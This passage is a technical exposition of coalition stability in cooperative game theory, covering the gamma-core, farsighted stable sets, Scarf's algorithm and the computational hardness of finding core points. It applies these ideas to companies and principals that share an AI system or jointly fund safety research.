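Chander and Tulkens developed the gamma-core for countries that pollute one another, where a country outside a treaty benefits from pollution cuts it does not help pay for. They prove that the gamma-core is non-empty if damage is proportional to pollution, or if all countries value consumption and clean air in the same way.

Other economists reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that the remaining countries keep a treaty when one leaves. Chander and Tulkens cite Carraro and Siniscalco, who found in 1993 that the advantage of leaving grows with the size of the treaty, so only small treaties last.

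A simple version of the model reproduces both results. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *a* units costs a country a²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because the next one would cost it more than 1. In a treaty with k members, each member cuts k units, because each unit is worth k to the members together.

| Members of the treaty | Each member gets | A leaver gets if the rest stay | A leaver gets if the rest break up |
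|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |

Under the gamma expectation, the treaty of ten is stable. A country that left alone would see its payoff fall from 50 to 9.5, and even nine countries leaving together would get only 41.5 each. If the remaining members instead stay together, countries gain by leaving until only three members remain. A treaty of three raises the world's total payoff from 95 to 143, a gain about 12% as large as the gain from a treaty of ten.

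The same arithmetic applies to companies that do safety research if each unit of research protects all of them equally. Such research is especially vulnerable to free riding because outsiders get the full benefit and pay none of the cost. In the treaty example, each new member helps an outsider more than twice as much as it helps an existing member.

Abe and Funaki study public goods that favour members, assuming that a larger group always helps its members more than it helps outsiders. If each new member also adds at least as much to members' payoffs as the one before, then under the projective expectation the grand coalition is stable and no other grouping is. In the example, this would be true if less than half of the benefit of each group's work reached outsiders. Companies could therefore make a shared AI more stable by keeping some safety findings to themselves, but this would leave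 people outside the agreement less protected.

Payments can also help when principals differ. Suppose three companies have the same costs as before, but each unit of research is worth 3 to company 1 and 1 to each of the others. Acting separately, they get payoffs of (10.5, 4.5, 4.5). Their total payoff is highest if each does 5 units, but without payments this gives (32.5, 2.5, 2.5), so companies 2 and 3 would rather leave.

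Chander and Tulkens's solution divides the extra cost of cooperating in proportion to how much each party values the result. They compare this division to a Lindahl equilibrium. In this example the extra cost is 32, so company 1 bears 19.2 and the others bear 6.4 each. The payoffs are (21.3, 8.1, 8.1), which is in the gamma-core. If payments are impossible, company 1 can do 7 units while the others do 3.5 each. This gives (17.5, 7.9, 7.9), which is also stable under the gamma expectation, but the total payoff is lower.

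If the other two stayed together, company 2 could get 8.5 by leaving, which is more than 8.1. Company 3 is in the same position, and company 1 could get 16.5. These payoffs add up to 33.5, which is less than the 37.5 that full cooperation yields, so larger payments can hold the group together, for example with payoffs of (18.5, 9.5, 9.5).

Eyckmans and Finus (2009) propose a sharing scheme of this kind. It first gives each member what it would get by leaving, then divides the rest. Among the coalitions whose total payoff covers these amounts, the scheme stabilises those with the highest total payoff for everyone, including outsiders. It could not stabilise the treaty of ten, because each country could get 81.5 by leaving, so the treaty would need 815 and has only 500.

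### When cooperation hurts outsiders

In a commercial race, a group usually does worse when other groups cooperate. The gamma expectation, that a leaver's rivals will act separately, is then the most optimistic one.

Abe and Funaki analyse price competition in which larger groups have lower costs. Suppose five companies sell access to equivalent AI models. A group of s companies has a unit cost of 6 − s, and customers buy 12 − p units at price p. The largest group wins the whole market if it charges no more than the next-largest group's cost.

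All five companies together can charge 6.5 and earn 30.25, or 6.05 each. If four leave, they can charge at most 5, the remaining company's cost, and earn 5.25 each. Three that leave earn 2.67 each if the other two stay together and 4.67 each if those two separate. Smaller groups earn at most 3.5 each. No group gains by leaving, however it expects the others to group themselves, so the equal split is stable.

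It would not be stable if three companies could work almost as cheaply as five. In another of Abe and Funaki's examples, the cost per unit is 1 for five companies, 2 for three and 7 for two. Three companies can then leave, charge 7 and earn 8.33 each.

When mergers affect outsiders, they can also reduce total earnings. Suppose three companies earn 4 each when separate. If two merge, they earn 9 together, but they take customers from the third, which falls to 1. If all three merge, they earn 11. Each merger raises the combined earnings of the companies that merge, since 9 is more than 4 + 4 and 11 is more than 9 + 1, but the total for all three falls from 12 to 11.

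This cannot happen without externalities, because a merger that helps its members then raises the total. Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, gives a stronger condition similar to convexity. In ordinary games, convexity means that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. Under Hafalir's condition, the grand coalition is efficient and a suitably defined core is non-empty.

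Players can end up in an inefficient grouping even if any set of groups would profit from merging. Montero (2021) shows this in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* for bargaining in which each proposer is chosen at random.

### Coalitions that can threaten others

Some coalitions can directly harm outsiders, as when a company that hosts a shared AI might be able to shut it down. Bludov and Musin model this by giving each coalition S, in addition to its feasible set V(S), a set T(S) of payoff vectors for the players outside S. S can block an arrangement if its members could do better alone, as before, or if the outsiders' payoffs lie in the interior of T(S).

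Suppose three principals can produce nothing of value, so every coalition's total is 0 and (0, 0, 0) is in the core. Now suppose principal 3 can impose a loss of 1 on the other two, and so can upset any arrangement that gives those two a total of less than 1. No coalition can produce a total of 1, so the core is empty.

The fractional core is also empty. Any vector in it would need support from a balanced family of coalitions, through either production or threats. Coalitions that include principal 1 or 2 have no useful threats, so they can support only payoffs of 0 for those two, which is less than the 1 they need.

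If all three principals can make the same threat, the fractional core contains (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), since each pair then has a total of exactly 1. But only the threats support this vector. The principals still cannot produce anything, so the core remains empty and they cannot carry out the arrangement.

Bludov and Musin prove that the fractional core is non-empty if the game meets a convexity condition and the power to threaten is symmetric. Symmetry means that however the principals are divided into two sides, either each side's threats outweigh what the other can produce or neither side's do. The example with one threatening principal breaks this rule because principal 3 can overpower the other two, but they cannot overpower it. A shared AI with a single host could have the same imbalance if only the host can shut the system down.

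## Farsighted coalitions and chains of defection

The recursive core accounts for the outsiders' response, but it does not let anyone move again after that. Principals who share an AI can usually keep moving, so one exit may lead to another, and then to a new agreement among all of them.

In the safety research example, suppose company 1 leaves and company 2 then leaves as well:

| Step | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 |
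|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Company 1 leaves | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Company 2 leaves the remaining pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three get back together | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This is the threat behind the gamma expectation. Company 2 loses at first but ends up with 4, so if company 1 foresees this, it has no reason to leave.

### Judging a move by where it leads

John Harsanyi proposed in 1974 that coalitions should judge a move by the final outcome it leads to. Chwe developed the idea in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994) for coalitions that expect others to react to their moves, and others to react to those reactions, "without limit".

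An outcome y *farsightedly dominates* an outcome x if a chain of outcomes y₀, y₁, …, yₘ leads from x = y₀ to y = yₘ, where a coalition Sₖ has the power to change each yₖ₋₁ into yₖ, and

uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(yₖ₋₁) for every member i of Sₖ.

Each mover compares its payoff at the end of the chain with its payoff when it moves. In the example, (4, 4, 4) farsightedly dominates (6, 3, 3), because company 2 prefers 4 to 3 when it leaves the pair, and all three companies prefer 4 to 1 when they reunite.

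The definition leaves out what the movers get before the chain ends, which could matter for a shared AI. If the companies need a year to rebuild the joint system, company 2 loses 2 during that year and gains 1 in each later year, so it takes two more years to break even.

Harsanyi was responding to the *stable set*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in 1944. A *farsighted stable set* F keeps their two conditions but uses farsighted dominance:

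- No outcome in F farsightedly dominates another outcome in F.
- Some outcome in F farsightedly dominates each outcome outside F.

In the example, (4, 4, 4) forms a farsighted stable set by itself because it farsightedly dominates every other outcome. The same is true of (6, 3, 3). Company 1 can leave the group of three, and if the companies are all separate, companies 2 and 3 gain by forming a pair. If company 1 is in a pair with company 3, it can leave, expecting companies 2 and 3 to pair up next. The outcomes in which company 2 or company 3 free-rides each form a farsighted stable set too, so the example has four such sets with one outcome each.

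Foresight can therefore deter the first exit or encourage it, depending on what the companies expect. *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) defines a related set for games like this one and proves that every such set contains a single payoff vector.

### Three outcomes that keep replacing one another

Example B, where each pair that leaves gets 2 for one member and 1 for the other, behaves differently. Suppose the principals can't use lotteries or payments, and the only possible outcomes are the three pairs' policies: (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2).

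| Current outcome | Pair that gains by moving | New outcome | Outcome after the next pair moves | Original mover who ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 and 3 | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | Principal 2, from 1 to 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 3 and 1 | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 0) | Principal 3, from 1 to 0 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 1 and 2 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | Principal 1, from 1 to 0 |

Longer chains create no new dominance here. For (1, 0, 2) to farsightedly dominate (2, 1, 0), principals 2 and 3 would have to make the first move, but principal 2 would end up with 0 instead of 1. Each outcome therefore dominates exactly one of the others.

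No farsighted stable set exists among these outcomes. A set with two or three of them fails because one member dominates another. A set containing only (2, 1, 0) fails because (2, 1, 0) dominates (1, 0, 2) but not (0, 2, 1), and the other two single-outcome sets fail in the same way. The empty set fails because it leaves every outcome undominated.

Chwe's *largest consistent set* assumes more cautious movers, who are deterred from a move if it might leave any of them no better off. A set K of outcomes is consistent when an outcome x belongs to K if and only if, for every move by a coalition S from x to an outcome y, some outcome z in K either is y or farsightedly dominates y, and leaves at least one member of S no better off than at x. The largest consistent set contains all the others.

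In Example B, it keeps all three outcomes. If principals 2 and 3 move from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 2, 1), the result might be (1, 0, 2), which leaves principal 2 with 0. The last column of the table gives the corresponding reason for the other two profitable moves. A move by any other pair fails immediately because one member loses.

The largest consistent set rules out very little. Suppose the principals could also end up with no AI at all, with payoffs (0, 0, 0). The set would include that outcome too, because if principals 1 and 2 formed a pair, principals 2 and 3 might then break it up and leave principal 1 with 0 again. Chwe described the set as "not so good at picking out, but ruling out with confidence". A more cautious version by Mauleon and Vannetelbosch assumes that movers give every possible ending some probability. This version excludes (0, 0, 0), since principals 1 and 2 would both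 gain on average by forming a pair.

The largest consistent set at least exists in many games where other solutions do not. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) proves that it is never empty when utility is transferable. *Axiomatic Approach to Farsighted Coalition Formation* (Kimya, 2024) gives the first list of axioms that single it out in finite games, and a corresponding list for the farsighted stable set.

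### Who decides what outsiders get

Harsanyi's own definition lets a coalition choose a payoff vector for everyone, as long as the coalition could secure its own part. This is harmless in the ordinary core, because a departing coalition considers only its own payoffs. But if other moves follow, the outsiders' payoffs affect what they do next. Ray and Vohra (2015) therefore object in *The Farsighted Stable Set* that Harsanyi gives a departing coalition complete power over other people's payoffs.

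Suppose three principals can pay one another. Any two can secure a total of 3, all three can secure 6, and each gets 0 alone. Ray and Vohra (2013), in a draft of *The Farsighted Stable Set*, show how Harsanyi's rules make (1, 1, 4) stable, even though principals 1 and 2 could get 3 between them by leaving. Starting from (2, 2, 2), the chain would go like this:

1. Principal 3 takes 0 and assigns 6 to principal 1, giving (6, 0, 0).
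2. Principal 2 takes 0 and assigns 6 to principal 3, giving (0, 0, 6).
3. Principals 1 and 2 take 1 each, giving (1, 1, 4).

Every mover prefers the end of the chain to the point at which it moves. But principal 3 cannot make the others give everything to principal 1, and principal 2 cannot give principal 3 a payoff that the group no longer produces. The same rules prevent (2, 2, 2) from being stable, because the last coalition to move would have to be a pair, and no pair can provide 2 for each of its members.

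Ray and Vohra fix this with *coalitional sovereignty*. When a coalition moves, any group with no members in the coalition keeps its membership and payoffs. The movers can choose any payoffs they can secure for themselves. An outcome must also specify how the principals are grouped, and each group can have only what it can produce.

Under these rules, (2, 2, 2) is farsightedly stable by itself. In any other arrangement, at least one principal gets less than 2. If that principal leaves a larger group, the other two have at most 3 between them, so one of them also gets less than 2 and leaves. All three then get 0 and agree on (2, 2, 2). The vector (1, 1, 4) fails, because if principals 1 and 2 leave and take 1.5 each, principal 3 cannot bring them back.

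The argument also works without payments. In Example A, the shared AI gives each principal 3, and every pair's policy serves only one of its members. The outcome (3, 3, 3) is farsightedly stable because any principal who gets less than 3 would leave to force a return to it.

More generally, Ray and Vohra prove that a payoff vector forms a farsighted stable set by itself exactly when it is efficient and *separable*. Separability means that whenever some groups can secure the vector's payoffs for their own members and other principals remain, some group of the remaining principals can do the same. All separable vectors are in the core, at least when merging two groups never shrinks what they can achieve. Every vector in the interior of the core, where no smaller coalition can match what the vector gives its members, is separable. Vectors on the edge of the core may or may not be separable.

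This is reassuring for principals who have found a core arrangement with some slack. The ordinary core is defined by single defections, but arrangements in its interior also survive chains of defections of any length. But the theorem assumes that a coalition's payoffs do not depend on how outsiders group, so it does not apply to the three companies doing safety research.

### When a boycott pays

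Outcomes on the edge of the core can be much less secure. In the voting version of the bank, airline and charity example, the bank needs one ally to set the AI's policy, and the only core outcome is (100, 0, 0).

But suppose the airline and the charity withdraw together, and the AI does nothing without a majority. Everybody then gets 0. The bank cannot bring the other two back by offering them 0, so all three might agree on (60, 25, 15), which would leave the airline and the charity better off even though they gained nothing at first by withdrawing.

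Ray and Vohra show that every farsighted stable set in this game fixes the bank's payoff at some number between 0 and 100 and includes every possible division of the rest. The theory does not determine that number, so the bank could get 60 or 5.

Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, point out that these sets rely on inconsistent expectations. Suppose the bank's share in the set is 60. At (65, 35, 0), the airline will join a boycott only if it expects to end up with more than 35, and at (65, 0, 35) the same is true of the charity. Both boycotts lead to the same position, in which everyone has 0. From there, the bank gets 60 and the airline and the charity share only 40, so their expectations cannot both be correct.

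Dutta and Vohra instead give all the principals one shared expectation, which specifies who moves next from each outcome and where they go. It must satisfy three conditions:

- No coalition can gain by moving away from a resting point, given what everyone expects to follow.
- Everyone who is expected to move gains by the end of the chain.
- The coalition expected to move has no other move that would be better for all its members.

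In the bank's case, one solution has three resting points: (60, 20, 20), (80, 20, 0) and (80, 0, 20). If the principals are all at 0, everyone expects them to agree on (60, 20, 20). At (80, 20, 0), the charity would like a boycott, but the airline does not join because it would get 20 either way. This solution is far more precise than a whole line of possible divisions, although similar solutions exist with other numbers in place of 60.

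The last condition also rules out plans that depend on someone else making a mistake. In an example from Dutta and Vohra, two players get 1 each. Player 1 can move to a position where both have 0, and player 2 can then choose between (10, 10) and (0, 20). Under farsighted dominance, player 1's move counts as profitable because it could lead to (10, 10), even though player 2 would choose (0, 20). A firm would be making this error if it gave a partner full control of a shared model in the hope of a fair split.

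The largest consistent set can err in the opposite direction. If player 2's options were (2, 20) and (−2, 4), player 2 would choose the first, so player 1 should move. The set still includes the original outcome, because player 1 might fear that player 2 would choose the second.

Some farsighted stable sets avoid these problems. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra 2019) proves that sets with certain easily checked properties remain stable even when movers must choose their best moves and other coalitions may intervene. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton 2020) gives a counterexample to a lemma in the proof and an additional condition under which the lemma holds.

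### Remembering who left

Dutta and Vohra's expectations depend only on the current outcome, so nobody can be treated differently for having caused it. Dutta and Vartiainen (2020), in *Coalition formation and history dependence*, drop this restriction. In one of their examples, three players get 3 each, and any two can break up this arrangement, leaving everyone with 0. Any two can then form a pair that gives them 4 each and the third player 0.

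Without memory, everyone expects a particular pair to form after a breakup, and that pair gains by causing one. With memory, everyone can expect that if players 1 and 2 cause the breakup, players 2 and 3 will pair up and exclude player 1, so player 1 refuses to take part. Similar expectations deter the other pairs, so (3, 3, 3) is stable.

Example B also has a solution with memory. Suppose everyone expects any exit to be followed by exactly one more move around the cycle. If principals 2 and 3 upset (2, 1, 0), principals 3 and 1 will move next, and principal 2 will end up with 0 instead of 1. The same expectation deters exits from the other two outcomes. This requires memory because (0, 2, 1) must be a resting point if the principals start there but not if they reach it by an exit. Dutta and Vartiainen prove that a solution with memory exists in every game with finitely many outcomes.

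This kind of deterrence seems fairly realistic for firms that share an AI, since they can usually see which firm left and can refuse to work with it later. It would be weaker if a firm could leave through a subsidiary or blame the breakup on someone else.

### From stability to actually getting there

Even if a shared arrangement would last, the principals may never reach it. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) separates the question of whether an arrangement lasts from the question of whether players reach it. Farsighted stable sets describe which outcomes can persist, but they don't include probabilities or discounting of future payoffs. The paper gives an example in which players cycle through four states, none of which looks unusual by itself, and never reach full cooperation. Companies that start with separate AI systems face this problem before they face defection.

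Another objection, made by Dekel (2023) in *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior* and by earlier writers, is that farsighted dominance compares the end of a chain with the mover's current position, even if that position is about to disappear. Suppose a principal gets 5 from a shared AI that will soon collapse and leave the principal with 1. Leaving now for an outcome worth 3 is sensible, but the definition counts it as a loss.

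Foresight also affects whether principals should change their own voting rules. Suppose a shared AI's policy needs 75 of 100 votes, and 75 principals consider lowering the threshold to 51 to pass one popular change. A later majority could then use the lower threshold against some of them. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) uses Chwe's framework to study rules that survive votes on whether to replace them. It finds that more rules are self-maintaining when voters anticipate where a change would lead.

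### How far ahead people look

The theories so far assume that everyone can follow a chain of defections of any length. Laboratory evidence suggests that people look ahead, but not that far. In *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016) had participants form networks. Networks that were stable for shortsighted or perfectly farsighted players did not emerge if people who looked only a few steps ahead had reason to change them.

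Other experiments are broadly consistent with this. In *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, Carrillo and Gaduh ran a six-player game in which a link needed both players' consent. Players tended to settle on a network that was stable against one-step changes if one existed, and did not settle otherwise. In *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation* (2014), Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues note that models of shortsighted players sometimes fail to predict what people do, and that people anticipate one another only to a limited extent.

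These participants were forming links in a laboratory. Firms negotiating over an AI might see further ahead because they could hire advisers and simulate possible responses. But a real negotiation has far more possible moves than a laboratory game, and firms cannot be sure of one another's payoffs.

Theorists have responded by giving players a limited horizon. In *Limited Farsightedness in Priority-Based Matching*, Atay, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2022) have each mover compare its current position with the one k moves later, or with the end of the chain if that comes sooner. In the safety research example, company 2 will not leave the pair if k is 1, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 1. If k is 2, it leaves because it foresees the return to 4. Company 1, whose exit starts the chain, would get 6 after one move, 1 after two and 4 after three. If k is 1, it will therefore leave even if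 company 2 would go on to force it back.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) takes a similar approach to treaties. A country accepts a sequence of coalitions only if, after a fixed number of steps, it does at least as well as it would alone. Herings and Khan (2025), in *Network stability under limited foresight*, allow players to differ in how far they look ahead. They define a set of networks that always exists and is unique, and prove that adding and removing links always leads into it. Their set avoids the multiple answers that perfect foresight gives, although it can change with how far each player looks ahead.

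Looking further ahead would not settle the disagreement over what to expect. In the safety research example, suppose company 1 leaves because it expects the other two to stay together, and company 2 leaves because it expects all three to reunite. The companies are now separate and get 1 each. Company 1 may wait for the others to pair up again while they wait for it to return. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a more general stable set that always exists and allows players to hold different beliefs, but this does not guarantee that they will all get what they expect.

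A contract clause could reduce the need for foresight by specifying what happens after a company leaves. If the clause dissolved the joint system whenever one company left, company 1 would need to look only one move ahead to see its payoff fall from 4 to 1. But companies 2 and 3 would get 3 each by ignoring the clause and only 1 each by obeying it, so they would want to renegotiate once company 1 left. The clause would deter company 1 only if company 1 believed they could not renegotiate.

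Designers of AI systems may prefer a test that ignores later moves because it is easier to apply. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), which studies groups of language-model agents, mainly uses *Nash stability*, meaning that no single agent would rather switch to another group. One reason is that, under the paper's assumptions, the time a computer needs to check Nash stability grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

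## How hard it is to find a stable point

Testing whether any single agent would rather switch groups is quick, but an arrangement is in the core only if no possible group would rather break away. Ten principals can form 1,023 coalitions, and 100 can form about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion coalitions a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all for 100 principals.

Principals who want a stable arrangement have to describe the game by working out what each coalition can secure. They may also want to find an arrangement in the core, or to check whether a proposed one is in the core, which is sometimes harder than finding one.

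If coalitions are entitled to shares of an AI's time, the principals' payoffs from each project determine every feasible set, so a game with 100 principals and 20 projects can be described with only 2,000 numbers. Fallbacks are harder to describe, because what a coalition could build may depend on exactly who is in it.

### Scarf's algorithm on a small example

Scarf's proof that balanced games have a core relies on a result about tables of numbers, now known as Scarf's lemma. Faenza, He and Sethuraman (2023), in *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages*, illustrate it with a table that happens to match Example B, where each pair of principals can get 2 for one member and 1 for the other:

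| | 1 alone | 2 alone | 3 alone | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Principal 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Principal 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Entries of 0, 1 and 2 are real payoffs. Larger entries are placeholders for principals outside the coalition, set high so that an outsider never counts as an obstacle to it.

Each principal has one unit of time to divide among the options that include it. Three columns form a *feasible basis* if there is exactly one way for the principals to use up all their time on those options. Three columns form an *ordinal basis* if, in every column of the table, at least one principal has an entry no higher than its lowest entry in those three.

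Scarf's lemma guarantees that some set of columns, as many as there are principals, is both a feasible basis for the balancing equations and an ordinal basis for the payoff table. Taking each principal's lowest payoff among these columns gives a payoff vector that no coalition in the table can beat for all its members. The coalitions with positive weight form a balanced family, and each can give its members these payoffs, so in a balanced game the grand coalition can give them to everyone.

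The algorithm keeps one basis of each kind and changes them in turn until they are the same. Ties would make some steps ambiguous, so we give principal 3 slightly more time, 1.02 units. The feasible basis starts with everyone alone. The ordinal basis starts with the same columns, except that the pair with the highest entry in principal 1's row, 2 and 3, replaces "1 alone". Each round has two steps:

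1. The column that only the ordinal basis contains enters the feasible basis. The principals move time into that option until another option in the basis has none left, and that option drops out.
2. The same option drops out of the ordinal basis. Exactly one other column can replace it to form a new ordinal basis.

| | Feasible basis, with time spent | Ordinal basis | Lowest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
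| Start | 1 alone (1), 2 alone (1), 3 alone (1.02) | 2 alone, 3 alone, 2 and 3 | (3, 0, 0) |
| Round 1 | 1 alone (1), 3 alone (0.02), 2 and 3 (1) | 3 alone, 2 and 3, 3 and 1 | (1, 2, 0) |
| Round 2 | 1 alone (0.98), 2 and 3 (1), 3 and 1 (0.02) | 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Round 3 | 1 and 2 (0.49), 2 and 3 (0.51), 3 and 1 (0.51) | Unchanged | (1, 1, 1) |

In round 1, principals 2 and 3 move their time into their joint option. Principal 2 runs out of time first, so "2 alone" leaves both bases, and the pair of 3 and 1 enters the ordinal basis. After round 3, the two bases match. If we reduce principal 3's extra time to zero, each pair gets a weight of 1/2.

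With lotteries, the three principals can go further and get 1.2 each, the core arrangement found earlier with Shapley's proof.

The table lists one payoff vector per coalition. If a coalition can choose from a continuous range of payoff vectors, we have to list a finite selection and repeat the procedure with finer lists. Martínez Mori and Toriello note that Scarf's proof therefore reaches an exact core point only in the limit.

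### Why the search ends

Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, gives a short argument that the algorithm never returns to an earlier position. Each position along the way has exactly two neighbours, the previous position and the next one, so returning to it would require a third. The path cannot return to the start either, because the start has only one neighbour. There are finitely many positions, so the path must stop, and it can stop only where the two bases match. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) provides a version of the argument for the Lean proof checker, with the positions as rooms connected by doors.

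The argument needs the small adjustment that removed ties because, as Faenza and colleagues point out, the algorithm can cycle without one. They also cite examples in which the algorithm's route is fixed and its length grows exponentially, even though other methods find an answer quickly.

In some cases the algorithm needs relatively few rounds. The stable marriage problem is to pair men with women so that no man and woman would both rather be with each other than with their partners. Faenza and colleagues prove that, with a suitable rule for ties, the number of rounds for this problem grows no faster than the square of the number of people. But with the usual kind of table, every matching the algorithm finds gives at least one person the best partner they could have in any stable matching, so it can never find a compromise in which nobody does. Principals who care about fairness should therefore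 not just accept the first stable arrangement an algorithm finds.

### Problems with a guaranteed answer

In 1994, the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph", a class of problems whose solutions exist because a path must end somewhere. In its basic problem, a program takes any position and returns the next and previous positions on its path. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist. The number of positions can be exponential in the size of the program, so following the path may take far too long.

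Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009) proved in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* that finding a core point of a balanced game without transferable utility is *PPAD-complete*. This means that the problem is in PPAD and that we can translate every other problem in PPAD into it in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding core points would therefore also let us find Nash equilibria in polynomial time.

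Scarf's algorithm, combined with Todd's rule for assigning a direction to each step, places the problem in PPAD. Kintali and colleagues prove that it is as hard as any other problem in the class. They start from a problem already known to be that hard, finding a fixed point (a point that a given function maps to itself), and translate it in three steps into finding a point in the core.

The first step uses a game in which bloggers fill their blogs with original posts and posts copied from others, in order of preference. Nobody can copy more from a blog than its owner wrote. Suppose 70% of X's blog is original, and another blogger likes X's posts best and their own second best. That blogger fills 70% of their blog with X's posts and writes the other 30%, which computes 1 − 0.7. Other small groups of bloggers can add, halve and compare numbers. These groups can be combined to compute any given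 function, and the bloggers reach an equilibrium only at a fixed point of that function.

In the second step, the bloggers become members of possible coalitions and rank them. A solution divides each member's time among coalitions. It is stable if every coalition has a member who spends all their time in coalitions they like at least as much as that one. The third step uses each member's ranking of a coalition as their payoff from it. A core point of the resulting game gives a stable division of time, and hence the fixed point.

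The games produced this way have relatively few coalitions that can achieve anything, so the difficulty does not come only from the number of coalitions. Kintali and colleagues show that finding an approximate solution is also hard. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to a solution in time polynomial in both the game's size and the precision required.

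*On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to organisations that share data to train their own machine-learning models. Each organisation's payoff is the benefit of the data it receives minus the cost of sharing its own. If benefits have diminishing returns and costs rise at an increasing rate, the game is balanced, so a stable exchange exists. Finding one is still PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PPAD), even if only coalitions up to a fixed size can block. Without those two conditions, a stable exchange may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check).

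*Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete* (Csáji, 2026) considers principals who form groups, with each joining at most one. A stable grouping may not exist in general, but one must exist if the possible groups have a certain structure. Finding one is then PPAD-complete, even if every group has at most three members and each principal has at most three groups to choose from.

These results all concern the hardest cases. In simulations by Song and colleagues, the number of steps in an algorithm like Scarf's grew only in proportion to the number of organisations. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms, and the conclusions of Csáji's November 2026 paper still depend on that assumption.

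### When prices do the work

Some games have structure that makes a core point easy to find. Martínez Mori and Toriello describe a 1975 method by Guillermo Owen that finds one when players pool resources, sell what they make and can divide the money freely.

Suppose three firms pool chips and engineers to sell two AI services. A unit of the basic service takes one chip and one engineer and sells for 5. A unit of the premium service takes two chips and one engineer and sells for 7. Firm 1 has six chips, firm 2 has four engineers, and firm 3 has two of each. Together they can earn at most 34, by selling four basic units and two premium units.

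With one more chip they could earn 2 more, and with one more engineer 3 more. Under Owen's method, each firm receives the value of its resources at these prices, which gives them 12, 12 and 10. At the same prices, the inputs for each service cost what it sells for, so no coalition can earn more than its own resources are worth, and the division is in the core. A linear program finds the plan and the prices together without listing any coalitions, so the method also works for hundreds of firms.

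Prices also help find a stable point when the principals cannot pay each other. The convex program for Lindahl equilibria and the harmonic-entropy swaps for lists of principles both run quickly.

### Checking a given arrangement

An arrangement that somebody proposes comes with no prices. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that checking whether it is in the core is *coNP-complete*, even if each player contributes one unit of a single resource and nobody dislikes any of the goods. In this same setting, the highest-product rule easily finds a stable division of an AI's time. It is easy to prove that an arrangement is outside the core by naming a coalition and a plan that all its members prefer, but no comparably short proof is known in general for showing that an arrangement is in the core.

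Martínez Mori and Toriello's proof uses a classic puzzle. Suppose a firm has ten designers, ten engineers and ten lawyers, and a list of trios, one person from each profession, who are willing to work together. The puzzle is whether the firm can choose ten trios that include everyone exactly once. The proof turns the list into a game with one player for each person and one for each trio, and considers a plan that gives every player a payoff of 1. A coalition can block this plan only if it contains all 30 people and ten trios that solve the puzzle, so checking whether the plan is stable also answers the puzzle.

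In this example, each person gains only about 0.13% by blocking. If a coalition would leave only when each member gained at least 1%, the plan would be stable for any list of trios. This suggests that the hardest cases may matter less when people need a larger gain to leave, though it does not prove that checking for larger gains is easy.

Checking whether a division is in the core can be difficult even when utility is transferable. Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani (2025) report in *On the Core of the b-Matching Game* that this check is easy for assignment games, in which two sides form pairs, but coNP-hard for games based on flows through a network.

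Lindahl prices can serve as a certificate that a proposal is stable, because anyone can check whether they meet the three conditions for an equilibrium, which rule out blocking. The imaginary payments used for lists of principles serve the same purpose. But a core arrangement may have no such certificate, so a proposal without one may still be stable.

Martínez Mori and Toriello also tried to find the best stable plan for a particular goal, using data on Chicago's buses. The players were the city's 77 community areas, which can form about 10²³ coalitions, and the plan divided their riders' fares among 499 bus lines. Their algorithm starts with the plan that best meets the goal and searches for a coalition that would block it. If it finds one, it adds a constraint that rules out the plan and tries again.

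After 100 rounds, the search still found blocking coalitions. Each member of such a coalition could get about 1.5 times its current payoff when the goal was to help the worst-off area most, and about twice its current payoff when the goal was the highest total payoff. The search was hard partly because it looked for the best stable plan for each goal, rather than any stable plan. Because the payoffs were linear and money was the only resource, the plan with the highest product of payoffs, weighted by each area's contribution, would have been stable.

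Plans with the highest total payoff tended to favour wealthier areas in the north, and the coalitions that objected tended to be in the south. For these plans, the solver sometimes ran out of time before confirming that it had found the strongest objection.

If the core is empty, the same method can show which demands conflict. In the earlier example with two public goods and three players, player 3 will stay only if at least 7/9 of the resources go to the second good, but players 1 and 2 will stay only if at most 2/3 go to it. Knowing this might help the players look for a third good or an outside subsidy.

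### Sampling coalitions

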